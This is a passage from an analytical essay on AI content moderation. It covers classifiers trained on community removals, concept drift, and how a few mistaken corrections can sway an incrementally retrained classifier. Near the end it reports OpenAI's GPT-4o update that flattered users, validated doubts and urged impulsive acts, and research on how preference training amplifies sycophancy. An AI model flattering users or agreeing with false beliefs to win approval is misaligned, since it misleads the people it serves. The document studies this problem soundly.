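Training on a community's own removals worked best, but the scores would be lower on a real forum because the researchers used equal numbers of removed and unremoved comments. A classifier with precision and recall of 0.81 on such a test would wrongly flag 19% of acceptable comments. On the example forum, it would catch 567 of the 700 weekly violations but also flag about 1,770 acceptable comments, so its precision would be 24%.

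This method also needs many removals. The communities' training sets ranged from 2,600 to 248,000 comments, with a median of about 18,000. If half the comments in each set were removals and the example forum's moderators removed a tenth of its violations, they would take 19 weeks to make enough removals for the smallest set and about two and a half years for the median one.

An earlier dataset, NormVio, recorded which rule each removed comment had broken. Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, built it from about 52,000 Reddit conversations in 3,200 communities and sorted the violations into nine kinds, such as harassment, spam and off-topic comments. Their best model used the conversation and the community's rules and reached an F1 of 78.6 out of 100, which they describe as nearly 50% better than baselines that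 ignored context. The baseline for that figure appears to be Perspective, a general toxicity detector that isn't designed to find spam or off-topic comments, so the 50% exaggerates the value of context. On incivility, which toxicity detectors are designed to find, adding the community's name improved F1 by 8 points.

Some of the benefit came from learning which rule moderators would cite. For example, r/classicwow had no rule about harassment, so its moderators removed harassing comments under their civility rule. Adding the community's name corrected 154 false harassment verdicts, and 106 of those comments had broken incivility rules instead. Knowing which rule applies helps a forum explain its removals, but not decide whether a comment should stay up.

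### Whose norms a removal records

Developers need to clean removal logs before training on them. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million approvals and removals in 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. Of these actions, 13.5% were on comments that moderators had both approved and removed. Each of these disputed comments received at least two actions, so at most about 8% of the 3.7 million comments were disputed, not the one in seven reported in the paper's summary.

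In 87% of disputed cases, a bot acted first and a human acted last, usually to restore a comment the bot had removed. Developers should therefore train the classifier on the final action so that it doesn't learn the bot's mistakes. They should also leave out comments that moderators removed along with an entire thread, since some may not have broken any rule.

Even a clean log records the moderators' norms, which may differ from the members'. Suppose moderators remove every meme but most members enjoy them. A classifier trained on the removals would delete memes and still score very well on the test set, because the same moderators labelled it. To detect this, the developer could ask randomly chosen members to judge 100 removed posts and 100 others without seeing what the moderators did. If these members would keep most of the memes, the forum has to decide whose judgement the system should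 follow.

Upvotes are an easier way to gauge what members like. *VASTU* (2026), a benchmark of community values, treats comments above the 95th percentile of a community's scores as highly approved and uses those below the 70th as the contrasting group. The second group contains most comments, including many that members ignored. A low score therefore isn't evidence of a violation, though votes can help show what a community values.

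### Borrowing from other forums

A new forum can start with other communities' labels and then train further on its own. *Cross-community Adapter Learning (CAL) to Understand the Evolving Meanings of Norm Violation* (Freitas dos Santos, Cranefield and colleagues, 2023) does this with adapters, small networks inserted between the layers of a language model. Training changes only the adapters, which usually have about 3% as many parameters as the full model, so it takes less computing power and can work with less data.

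The researchers took examples from a software developers' chat, abusive messages to chatbots, and a dataset of hate speech written by people and models. They then tested the adapters on 639 Wikipedia edits containing hate speech, which one of the researchers had sorted into six kinds on behalf of the community.

| Kind of hate speech | Wikipedia edits | F1, borrowed labels only | F1, local labels only | F1, both |
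|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual harassment | 233 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Insults and ableism | 212 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Swearing | 126 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Anti-LGBTQIA+ attacks | 109 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Misogyny | 56 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Racism | 32 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Borrowed labels alone worked badly for swearing. Words such as "gay" and "sex" often appeared in the borrowed examples of swearing, so the adapter mislabelled other kinds of hate speech as swearing. Further training on Wikipedia edits corrected much of this. Borrowing labels helped most with misogyny, which had few local examples, and made almost no difference to sexual harassment, which had the most. The improvement in F1 for racism wasn't statistically significant.

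All of these edits were violations, so the experiment tested whether the system could tell kinds of hate speech apart, not whether it could find hate speech among ordinary edits. Kim and colleagues' pooled classifier is better evidence on the second task. It scored 0.73 with labels from 60 communities, which is worse than the 0.81 from local training but useful for a forum with no labels of its own.

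### Stating the rules in words

Written rules can also help a model apply other forums' labels to a new one. In *CPL-NoViD*, He, May and Lerman (2024) gave a language model the community's name, a rule and the conversation, then asked whether the last comment broke the rule. This method scored 78.2 on NormVio, compared with 76.5 for an earlier design that encoded each comment separately. With the same language model, the earlier design scored 77.8, so asking the question in words made little difference by itself.

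The method was more useful on communities missing from its training data. It beat the earlier design by 2.5 to 9 points in three of four communities and lost by 2.7 in the fourth. It still needed labels, scoring only 53.9 with 10 training examples for each kind of rule and 59.9 with 50.

Kim and colleagues found that giving ChatGPT a community's rules didn't improve its average score. They suggest that ChatGPT could already recognise common violations such as hate speech and spam, while communities' more specific criteria often couldn't be inferred from their official rules. The rules may also have changed since the removals in 2016–17. Adding the rules did raise ChatGPT's F1 from 0.32 to 0.48 in a fantasy football community, but a classifier trained on that community's removals scored 0.82.

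Rules also vary in how specific they are. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) gives examples from Reddit that range from "Do not post users' personal information" to "don't be a dick". A model can apply the first fairly directly, but it can learn almost nothing from the second about which behavior the community considers unacceptable.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* tested more detailed rules on newer models, using a benchmark of Bluesky posts called ModerationBench. The benchmark has four sets of 1,000 posts: a random sample, posts that Bluesky had moderated, unmoderated posts that resembled them, and posts from verified organisations. The researchers labelled every post themselves, then gave models Bluesky's definitions of each kind of violation, the reasons behind its policy, and details of what each kind includes and exempts. With definitions alone, the models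 flagged far too many posts. Adding the details roughly halved the number flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%.

The researchers also tried replacing the detailed policy with examples of Bluesky's past decisions, using the ten most typical posts for each kind of violation and ten safe posts. These were the results on the random sample:

| System | F1 with full written policy | F1 with examples |
|---|---|---|
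| Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22 because it missed 88% of the violations, although everything it flagged was a violation. The random sample contained fewer than 30 violations, so small differences between the models mean little. Using examples also made Gemma 4 about six times slower, and made labelling the benchmark 2.7 times as expensive with Gemini 3.5 and 32 times as expensive with GPT-5.6.

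Showing the models the moderated posts most similar to the one under review worked much worse, because the models then flagged too many posts. I suspect this is because those examples were all violations. A forum that uses examples should also include similar posts that its moderators decided to keep.

The researchers judged that 16.3% of the posts Bluesky had moderated were safe. They take this as a sign that Bluesky flags too many posts, but they may have read the policy differently from Bluesky's moderators. Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' detailed rules, and the researchers judged each post without the surrounding conversation. Either way, a system trained on Bluesky's decisions would learn to treat those posts as violations, while one that followed the researchers' reading of the policy would leave them up.

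Even a long policy doesn't settle every case. Gemma 4 and another model, Qwen 3.5, were given the same full policy and still sometimes disagreed about whether a post was rude or safe. When two of the researchers reviewed those disagreements, they agreed on which decision was better only 40% of the time.

### Watching what the community sanctions

People often learn a forum's unwritten norms by seeing what gets others into trouble. If a language model could do this, the forum wouldn't need written rules or thousands of labels. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated world where a newcomer has to run errands, such as ordering in a café and then leaving. Each community enforces one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as which door people must use. The newcomer doesn't know the norm, but anyone who breaks it gets a red X that everybody can see.

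After 200 steps, the model had to run new errands using its final written guess about the norm. An attempt succeeded only if the model completed both goals without breaking the norm.

| Newcomer | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| Best of four smaller open models | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| People, best attempt for each norm | 88.0% |

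Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals, so the errands themselves weren't the main problem. GPT-5.6 Sol was much better at following norms than at inferring them. It succeeded about twice as often when the researchers told it the norm. The human figure somewhat overstates human performance because it counts only the best of about four attempts at each of 25 norms.

The models' guesses improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after watching agents comply. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, wrongly guessed that agents must stay away from members of other social groups. It kept this guess while other agents broke the supposed rule 173 times without a sanction, and changed it only after receiving a red X itself. This is a serious weakness for moderation, because a forum's history shows a system only what happened to other people.

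Training helped a little. A small model that had never succeeded before training reached 13.7% on new norms of the same type, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn and colleagues used 48 arbitrary norms about how to write a message. Newcomers couldn't learn these norms from a record of the last ten discussions alone, even when the model was Claude Sonnet. A separate step to work out the norm and edit the message helped considerably, but the results varied with the norm and the model. Newcomers also copied unenforced habits, which began to hurt their performance when Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and made the habits long, such as opening with a sonnet. The strongest model's accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half.

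NormGym found less of this confusion. Li and colleagues added an unenforced habit to eight communities whose norms GPT-5.6 Sol had already learned perfectly, and the model never mistook the habit for the norm. This may be because a red X marks a single move, whereas a refused message could have broken the norm in many ways. A removed comment is more like a refused message, so moderators could help a system learn by marking the words that broke a rule.

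Both experiments used arbitrary norms so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew. Models may do better on real forums, where many norms are familiar. But developers would need this method most for unfamiliar norms.

### Choosing among the four

If a forum has fewer than a few hundred labels, the developer should usually start with written rules and use the labels to test the system. With several hundred, the developer can train the system on them together with labels from similar forums. With a few thousand removals, the forum's own history is enough to train on. These thresholds are rough, so the developer should compare the available methods on a random sample of the forum's posts, labelled by members of the target population, and repeat the comparison as the forum's norms change.

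The clarity of the rules can change this order. "No spoilers for a week after an episode airs" can go straight into a model's instructions, even if the forum has thousands of labels. A rule against rudeness needs examples of posts that do and don't break it. To test whether a rule is clear enough, the developer can ask five members to apply it to 50 posts. If they disagree more often than careless mistakes would explain, the model probably needs more than the rule's wording.

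The cost of errors matters too. With the written policy, Gemma 4 caught 67% of violations in Bluesky's random sample, and 42% of the posts it flagged were violations. With examples, it caught 92%, but its precision fell to 31%. On the example forum, the same rates of detection and false alarms would produce roughly these results each week:

| Gemma 4's guidance | Violations caught | Harmless posts flagged |
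|---|---|---|
| Written policy | 470 | 225 |
| Examples | 640 | 500 |

If moderators review every flagged post, the examples are probably worth using. Using them would catch about 170 more violations and add about 275 false alarms, which moderators could check in less than five hours at a minute each. If the system deletes posts automatically, the written policy is safer, though its 225 wrongful deletions a week would still be too many for most forums.

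Inferring norms from sanctions isn't reliable enough for deciding which posts to remove, but it could help with writing the rules. A model could read recent removals and suggest the norm behind them, and moderators and members could correct the wording. The model would then have a stated norm to follow, and the NormGym results suggest it is much better at following a stated norm than at inferring one.

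## Updating the system as the community's view changes

If a forum's members come to regard rough teasing as abuse, a classifier trained on older labels will keep accepting it. In *Ensemble and Incremental Learning for Norm Violation Detection*, Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer (2022) redesigned their Wikipedia vandalism detector to address this problem. The new system retrains as edits arrive and treats members' feedback as the truth about what violates the norm. Being able to build such a system doesn't settle whether it should follow its users that closely.

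### What changes when a norm changes

Concept drift is a change in p(y|X), the probability that the community counts a post with features X as a violation, where y is the post's label. Freitas dos Santos's (2024) doctoral thesis on the same system, *A Multi-Scenario Approach to Continuously Learn and Understand the Evolution*, gives the example of a word that a community used to prohibit and now accepts.

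Two other changes can look like a change in the community's view, even though members may still judge any given post as they did before. If a quarrel raises the number of abusive posts on the forum from 700 a week to 1,400, violations have become more common, which is a change in p(y). If members start to disguise insults with numerals, violations look different, which is a change in p(X|y).

Software can detect some changes by monitoring the posts. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for updating toxicity classifiers, tracks changes in all the text, changes in harmful text, and signs that the classifier is becoming less certain or missing more harm. In its tests, the last two kinds of signal caught shifts that monitoring all the text had missed. But members can change their minds about teasing while the teasing stays the same, and to detect that, somebody has to ask them again.

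A community's view can also change when its membership does, even if no member changes their mind. Suppose 20% of a forum's regulars and 80% of its newcomers consider rough teasing abuse. If newcomers grow from 10% to 60% of members, the share of the forum that considers it abuse rises from 26% to 56%, a majority.

### Learning from a batch of edits

The main version of the system collects edits into batches of 512. It trains several neural networks, each a small classifier with its own weights, and they decide by majority vote. For each batch it takes these steps:

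1. Count the violations and the regular (acceptable) edits.
2. Divide the number of regular edits by the number of violations to get the number of networks.
3. Give each network all the violations and an equal number of regular edits, with no regular edit going to more than one network.
4. Copy the edits that members gave feedback on until there are about as many copies as violations, and add the copies to every network's training set.
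5. Train each network on its set, going through it 200 times.
6. Discard the batch and begin the next one.

In a typical batch, 38 edits are violations and 474 are regular, so the system trains 12 networks (474 / 38 ≈ 12.5, rounded down), each on the same 38 violations and a different set of 38 regular edits. This avoids the class imbalance described earlier and still uses 456 of the 474 regular edits.

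If the community becomes more tolerant and a batch contains only 18 violations and 494 regular edits, the same calculation gives 27 networks. The system limits the number of networks to save computing time. With a limit of 12, it would copy violations until there were about 41, to match each network's share of the regular edits.

The system also checks whether violations have become much rarer relative to regular edits, which it treats as a sign of concept drift. This check detects a change in p(y), the proportion of edits that are violations. If members stopped objecting to teasing and began objecting to an equal number of memes, the proportion would stay the same and the check would miss the change. The networks could still learn it, because they train on every new batch whatever the check finds.

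Discarding each batch saves storage and prevents outdated labels from accumulating, but it can make the networks forget rare violations. If one post in a thousand is a threat, about 60% of 512-post batches will contain none (0.999⁵¹²), and training on those batches may overwrite what the networks had learned about threats. The thesis describes an alternative that retrains from scratch on all the data and gives newer posts more weight. This should make the networks less likely to forget threats, but it also keeps labels that reflect the old norm.

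### Learning from one edit at a time

Another version updates the networks after every edit, so it can respond sooner. It can't balance violations and regular edits within a batch, so it varies how many times it trains on each edit. If 7% of edits so far have been violations and the aim is to weight the two classes equally, each network trains about seven times on each violation (0.5 / 0.07) and about once for every two regular edits (0.5 / 0.93). The system draws the exact number at random. It also trains all the networks repeatedly on edits that received feedback.

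The 2022 version counts violations from the beginning, so it adjusts slowly when they become rarer. Freitas dos Santos later replaced this running count with a window of the most recent labels. The revised version also trains all the networks on a violation, just over half of them on an edit with feedback, and only one on a regular edit. With 12 networks, feedback reaches seven, the smallest majority. One training step usually changes a network only slightly, but a run of similar corrections could quickly change the verdict.

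### The Wikipedia experiment

Freitas dos Santos and colleagues tested both versions on the same 32,439 Wikipedia edits as before. They first trained and tested the system with the original labels.

To simulate a change in the norm, the researchers then split the edits into two halves, each with 1,197 cases of vandalism. The system learned from the first half with its original labels. In the second half, they sorted the vandalism into four groups of edits with similar features and relabelled the largest group, 618 edits, as regular. That left 579 cases of vandalism, or about 18 in every 512 edits.

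| Share of edits classified correctly | Batches | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Vandalism, original labels | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Regular edits, original labels | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Remaining vandalism, after the change | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Regular edits, after the change | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Relabelled edits, after the change | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Both versions learned to accept most of the relabelled edits. A system that never updated would presumably have accepted only about a tenth of them, since the batch version caught 91% of vandalism under the original labels. Both versions performed worse when the change began and then recovered, but the one-at-a-time version fell further and took longer to recover. The batch version did significantly better overall until the system had processed about 12,000 edits, which is as many posts as the forum receives in a little over eight days.

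The last row makes the one-at-a-time version look better than it is. That version tends to classify edits as regular, which was the correct label for every relabelled edit. A program that accepted everything would score 1.00 on that row and catch no vandalism. At the rates in the table, the one-at-a-time version would correctly accept about 35 more of the 618 relabelled edits than the batch version, but miss about 50 more of the 579 remaining cases of vandalism. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues also attribute its advantage on relabelled edits to its bias towards the regular label.

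A fairer test is how much more often each version accepts a relabelled edit than one that is still vandalism. The batch version accepted 87% of the relabelled edits and 13% of the remaining vandalism, a difference of 74 percentage points, compared with 71 for the other version. However, the published mean and standard deviation are the same for the batch version's relabelled edits and its regular edits. This could be a coincidence or a copying error, so small differences involving the 87% figure deserve little trust.

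The paper reports only the share of each kind of edit that the system classified correctly, which doesn't show how many false alarms a forum would get. At the rates for the original labels, the batch version would catch 635 of the forum's 700 weekly violations but also block about 957 acceptable posts, so only 40% of the posts it blocked would be violations. The 2021 classifier would catch fewer violations (447) but block far fewer acceptable posts (125).

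### What the simulated feedback leaves out

The experiment shows that the networks can learn a new boundary between acceptable and unacceptable edits when they get many consistent labels. It can't show that they would follow the views of Wikipedia's editors, because paid workers had given the original labels and the researchers decided which ones to change.

The simulated change was also unusually easy to learn. The researchers grouped the vandalism by the features that the networks use, so the edits they relabelled already had similar features. A real change might depend on something the features don't capture, such as whether the person being teased is a friend. The researchers also relabelled more than half of the vandalism as acceptable all at once. On a real forum, some members would probably change their minds before others, and the system would receive conflicting labels for the same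 kind of post for months.

Freitas dos Santos and colleagues acknowledged that their results depend on consistent feedback and planned to collect real feedback later. Two years later, the thesis still listed a process for collecting this feedback from community members as future research.

The thesis included a study with real participants, but it tested explanations rather than updates. In an online questionnaire, people rated how strongly they agreed that each of 20 sentences was hate speech, then rated it again after seeing which words had influenced the model. None of the three ways of presenting those words significantly changed people's ratings.

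This is mildly reassuring, because feedback would be less useful if explanations easily changed people's judgements. But participants' comments suggest that they already recognised explicit hate speech and noticed much the same words that the model relied on. They had also just given their own rating, which may have made them reluctant to change it. People who see the system's verdict on a borderline post before judging it themselves may be easier to influence, as the workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions were.

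### How a few mistaken corrections can take over

The system copies edits that have feedback because there may otherwise be too few of them to affect the networks. But the number of copies depends on the number of violations in the batch, not on how reliable the feedback is.

Suppose a batch contains 38 violations and members submit five corrections, all mistaken. The system copies each correction about seven times (38 / 5 = 7.6), which produces 35 copies. Each network then trains on 38 violations, 38 regular edits and these 35 copies, so copies of five mistakes make up nearly a third of its training set. If the corrections all concern posts that call someone a clown, and ten of the genuine violations use the same insult, the network trains on 35 examples that label the insult acceptable and ten that label it a violation.

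If there were only one correction, the system would copy it 38 times, so one member's mistake would influence the batch as much as 38 members independently correcting similar posts. Each correction therefore has the most influence when few people submit them, which is also when the developer has the least evidence that the community agrees. On a quiet forum, the rule would greatly help a small campaign to change the system's behavior.

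The experiment didn't test this danger. The researchers relabelled about 20 edits in every 512 and left about 18 violations, so if every relabelled edit counted as feedback, the system didn't need to make extra copies.

The revised version in the thesis greatly reduces the risk. It adds the copies to the pool of regular edits before dividing the pool among the networks. In the example, each network would get only two or three of the 35 copies, or about 3% of its training set. But real changes in the norm would take longer to affect the system. The revised version also assumes that users give feedback only to mark posts as acceptable. If users flag posts as unacceptable, the system would need to add those posts to the violations instead.

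A forum can limit the damage more directly by capping copies, for example at two per post. It can also compare the system's verdicts on a fixed set of posts before and after each update. If five corrections change the verdict on hundreds of posts, a moderator should read those corrections before the new version goes live.

### Labels lost through blocking

Blocking a post also prevents most members from judging it. If the forum deletes the post without keeping a record, only the author knows enough to contest the decision. The log of blocked edits that Freitas dos Santos and colleagues proposed in 2021 would let other members object, but only if they read it.

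Members can flag only the posts they see, so the system can learn that they have become stricter much more easily than it can learn that they have become more tolerant. Suppose the forum receives 200 posts of rough teasing a week. If the classifier accepts 180 of them and members start to regard teasing as abuse, they may flag half of those, which gives the system 90 new labels. If the classifier blocks 180 and members start to accept teasing, they will see only the other 20 and have no reason to flag them. The system will then receive no sign of the change unless someone who wrote a blocked post or read the log objects.

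The Wikipedia experiment simulated growing tolerance, the change that is harder to learn in practice. But it supplied a new label for each of the 618 edits, as if members had seen and corrected them all.

Missing labels can also lead the developer to train the system on its own mistakes, which would teach it to repeat them. The training procedure needs a label for every post in a batch, and the experiment had one for each. A real forum would have feedback on only some posts, so the developer might use the system's verdicts to label the rest. At the batch version's rates, the system would label 1,592 posts a week as violations before anyone responded, and 957 of them (60%) would be acceptable. Even if posters successfully contested a fifth of the wrongful blocks, about 55% of the remaining "violation" labels would still be wrong.

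Authors' objections aren't enough to solve this. Someone who posted real abuse has as much reason to contest a block as someone who didn't, and many people whose posts were wrongly blocked will give up or leave. The system can also appear to improve as this happens, because its decisions increasingly match labels it produced itself.

### Waiting, checking and sampling

The forum can wait a week before it trains on new posts, which would give members time to respond and moderators time to notice a campaign. At 10,000 posts a week, a batch of 512 covers less than nine hours, so without the wait the system might discard a batch before members had time to respond to it. Each batch would also reflect whoever was awake at the time. If European and American members had different norms, the networks might keep shifting between the two sets of norms, though neither group had changed its mind. If the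 forum needs to enforce a new norm sooner, moderators can do so by hand.

The forum can also require several people to confirm each correction before it affects training. Suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of accepting a mistaken correction. If the reviewers judge independently, at least two out of three will accept it 2.8% of the time. The forum should draw reviewers at random from the target population, as with the panels described earlier, and hide the correction and the system's verdict from them. If authors contested a fifth of the 957 wrongful blocks and each review took a minute, three reviews per contested block would take under ten hours a week, which could be split among many members.

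To learn about blocks that nobody contests, the forum can have reviewers judge a random sample of blocked posts. A 5% sample of the 1,592 weekly blocks contains about 80 posts. If 60% of them were acceptable, the true share of wrongful blocks would probably be between 49% and 71%. Each reviewed post can then count 20 times in training, to represent the blocked posts that nobody reviewed. This is safer than the copying rule, because the number of copies is based on the sampling rate. Reviewers still make mistakes, so the forum should get several reviews of each post. It should also mix in some accepted posts, so that reviewers can't assume the system blocked everything they see.

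A forum could instead release a random sample of blocked posts and see whether readers flag them. This would show how members react in the original conversation, but releasing 80 posts would expose people to about 32 violations a week. Random release is reasonable for rules about memes or staying on topic, but the forum should use reviewers for threats and abuse.

*Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that moderators can update without retraining its models. The system compares each new post with similar past cases in a library, and moderators edit the library when the policy changes. They can also find and delete a mistaken correction, which is much harder once a network has learned from it and the system has discarded the batch. The library would need acceptable posts as well as violations, since the models in the Bluesky study flagged too much when they were given only similar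 violations.

### Testing on later posts

Developers should test an updated system on posts written after those it trained on. With a random split, the system trains on some posts from after a change and is tested on similar ones, which makes adapting look easier than it is. A better routine is to train on posts up to Sunday, test the system on a random sample from the following week, and only then train on that week's posts. Members of the target population should label the sample, as before, and it should include posts that the system blocked.

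A good score on later posts doesn't show whether the norm has changed, so the forum can also ask members to judge the same 100 posts every six months. Because the posts stay the same, a consistent shift in the labels must come from the members. Mistakes would also change some answers, but about equally in both directions. If 18 posts moved from "acceptable" to "violation" and only four moved the other way, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

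The forum should ask both the people who judged these posts last time and a fresh sample of current members to judge them. If the original group's answers have changed, people have changed their minds. If only the fresh sample differs, the membership has probably changed. The system would need the same new labels in either case, but in the second, long-standing members might reasonably ask whether the forum should adopt a norm they do not share.

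## Deciding how far the system should follow its users

When new members outnumber old ones and want a different norm, retraining can make the system follow them, but somebody has to decide whether it should. A forum could let feedback change every rule, protect some rules from feedback, or have people review each change before it takes effect. It could also let each person's feedback change only what that person sees.

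### Reasons to adapt

The simplest reason to follow users is that norms belong to groups. If a forum's members accept rough teasing, a system that removes it is enforcing somebody else's norm. So if a system is meant to enforce the group's norm, its designers have good reason to consult the group. But this doesn't show that every norm deserves enforcement, since people can describe a norm accurately and still refuse to help enforce it.

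The meaning of a word can also change, as when people take a slur that others use against them and make it a friendly word among themselves. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on automated moderation of such reclaimed words, describes three levels of reclamation: individuals apply the word to themselves, the group adopts it as a symbol, and outsiders come to accept the new meaning. It also cites evidence that classifiers and language models disproportionately flag LGBTQIA+ people's use of slurs among themselves as harmful. A system that never updated its rule against slurs would keep penalising the people the rule was meant to protect.

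Following users doesn't automatically solve this problem. Suppose a reclaimed word appears in 100 posts, of which 70 are friendly exchanges within the group and 30 are attacks by outsiders. A system that learns one verdict for the word will either remove the 70 friendly posts or leave up the 30 attacks, so it has to learn from the context as well. The outcome also depends on which users the system follows. If most users are outside the group and flag the word wherever they see it, their feedback will teach the system to remove the friendly posts.

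A fixed system isn't neutral either, because its norms come from its developers and the people they hired. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a study which found that language models trained on human feedback moved towards the opinions of liberal, richer and better-educated people, and reflected the opinions of older and religious people less. Developers therefore can't defend a rule merely by saying that it was the default, but they may still have a good reason for it. For example, a company that blocks death threats on every forum imposes a norm, but few people would want each forum to vote on it.

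### When a community is cruel

A community can be cruel to its own members, as with the joke about the wheelchair user, or to outsiders. If members organise the harassment of a journalist and nobody on the forum objects, users will label all the posts acceptable. Collecting more labels or combining them better won't help, because the journalist isn't a user.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, make this argument about whole countries. They want developers to align AI with people's aspirations rather than their revealed preferences. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 worldwide experience violent discipline in a given month. They also cite surveys in which most people across much of the Middle East, North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa reject homosexuality. An AI system that reproduced the majority view in each place would have to endorse some of these practices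 and views.

Some of their figures show what people do rather than what they approve of. UNICEF also estimates that only about 30% of adults worldwide believe physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. A system that learned from adults' stated beliefs worldwide would therefore not conclude that physical punishment is necessary, although a majority in some countries believes it is. 68% of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but people can believe that and still disapprove of bribery.

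The surveys on homosexuality are stronger evidence because they measure attitudes. Measuring those attitudes better would only make the system reproduce them more accurately. None of these surveys shows how often online communities approve of cruelty. People choose which forums to join, so a forum may be much kinder or crueller than the country around it.

Developers can be cruel or ignorant too, as the treatment of reclaimed words shows. The argument supports some limit on what feedback can change, but it doesn't show that developers should set that limit alone.

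### When approval rewards flattery

A forum user who flags a post is usually judging someone else's writing, while a chatbot user who rates a reply is judging something written to please them. Such ratings can encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or praise them whether or not they deserve it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than other replies, both in a study of hypothetical situations and in one with live conversations.

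OpenAI had this problem with GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing an update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI had trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It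 called this an early assessment and didn't report a test of the ratings alone, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the shift they caused.

The checks before release also failed. Results on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users went well too. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded positively. The company later called this the wrong decision.

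The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that OpenAI had added to the training. If people reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in a trial too. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Asking users about a piece of advice a month later might reveal more, since by then they may know whether it worked.

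Forums have less of this problem when labels come from readers and randomly chosen reviewers. The problem could return if a forum relied on authors to correct the system, because authors have an interest in verdicts that favour them.

### How much preference training contributes

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how a small bias among raters can cause a large change in a chatbot's behavior. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a chatbot to earn high scores from a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of responses.

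Suppose a user states a false belief, and a share p of the chatbot's replies agree with it before this training. In the simplest case, all agreeing replies get one reward and all correcting replies get another. If the agreeing replies' reward is higher by g, the share that agree after training is

q = pe^(βg) / (pe^(βg) + 1 − p)

where β measures how strongly training favours high rewards over staying close to the original chatbot. If raters choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time, the usual reward model gives g = ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. A chatbot that originally agreed 30% of the time would then agree 34% of the time at β = 1 and 54% of the time at β = 5. If raters instead chose the correcting reply 55% of the time, the same training at β = 5 would reduce agreement to 14%.

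Whether training makes sycophancy worse therefore depends on which replies earn higher rewards. Shapira and colleagues measured this on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When they generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy became more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

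They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the replies, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer a reply that shares it. Thumbs-up data fits this case well, but the paper didn't test the conjecture.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that most sycophancy is present before preference training begins. They tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small open models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. Three benchmarks measured, respectively, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, how often it agreed with the user's opinions, and how far it protected the user's self-image when giving advice.

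Before preference training, models go through pre-training on large amounts of text and then supervised fine-tuning on example prompts and replies. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the sycophancy score after fine-tuning was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On the advice benchmark, fine-tuning raised scores from 41–53% to 75–84%, and preference training then changed them by no more than four points.

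The 92% figure understates how important preference training sometimes was. On the opinion benchmark, Tülu 3 scored 72.1% after pre-training, 84.8% after fine-tuning and 92.0% after preference training, so preference training accounted for over a third of the rise. Larger models that had been through preference training also wrote a sizeable part of the fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues therefore couldn't rule out that some of the sycophancy they attribute to fine-tuning came indirectly from human preferences.

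The two papers are compatible. Shapira and colleagues explain how preference training changes the amount of agreement a chatbot starts with, and Yang and colleagues ask where that starting amount comes from. Yang and colleagues also found some evidence of the bias that Shapira and colleagues describe. In all three models' preference data, the preferred replies scored higher on an internal measure of sycophancy than the rejected ones.

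A developer who wants less sycophancy therefore has to work on both. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward for replies that agree with a false belief by just enough that training doesn't increase agreement. In the example, subtracting 0.20 would keep agreement at 30%. This would need software that reliably detects agreement, and they didn't train a chatbot this way. To reduce the original 30%, the developer would have to change the earlier training data. Leaving out thumbs-up data wouldn't reduce it either, although doing so might prevent an increase.

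### When the system influences the people it learns from

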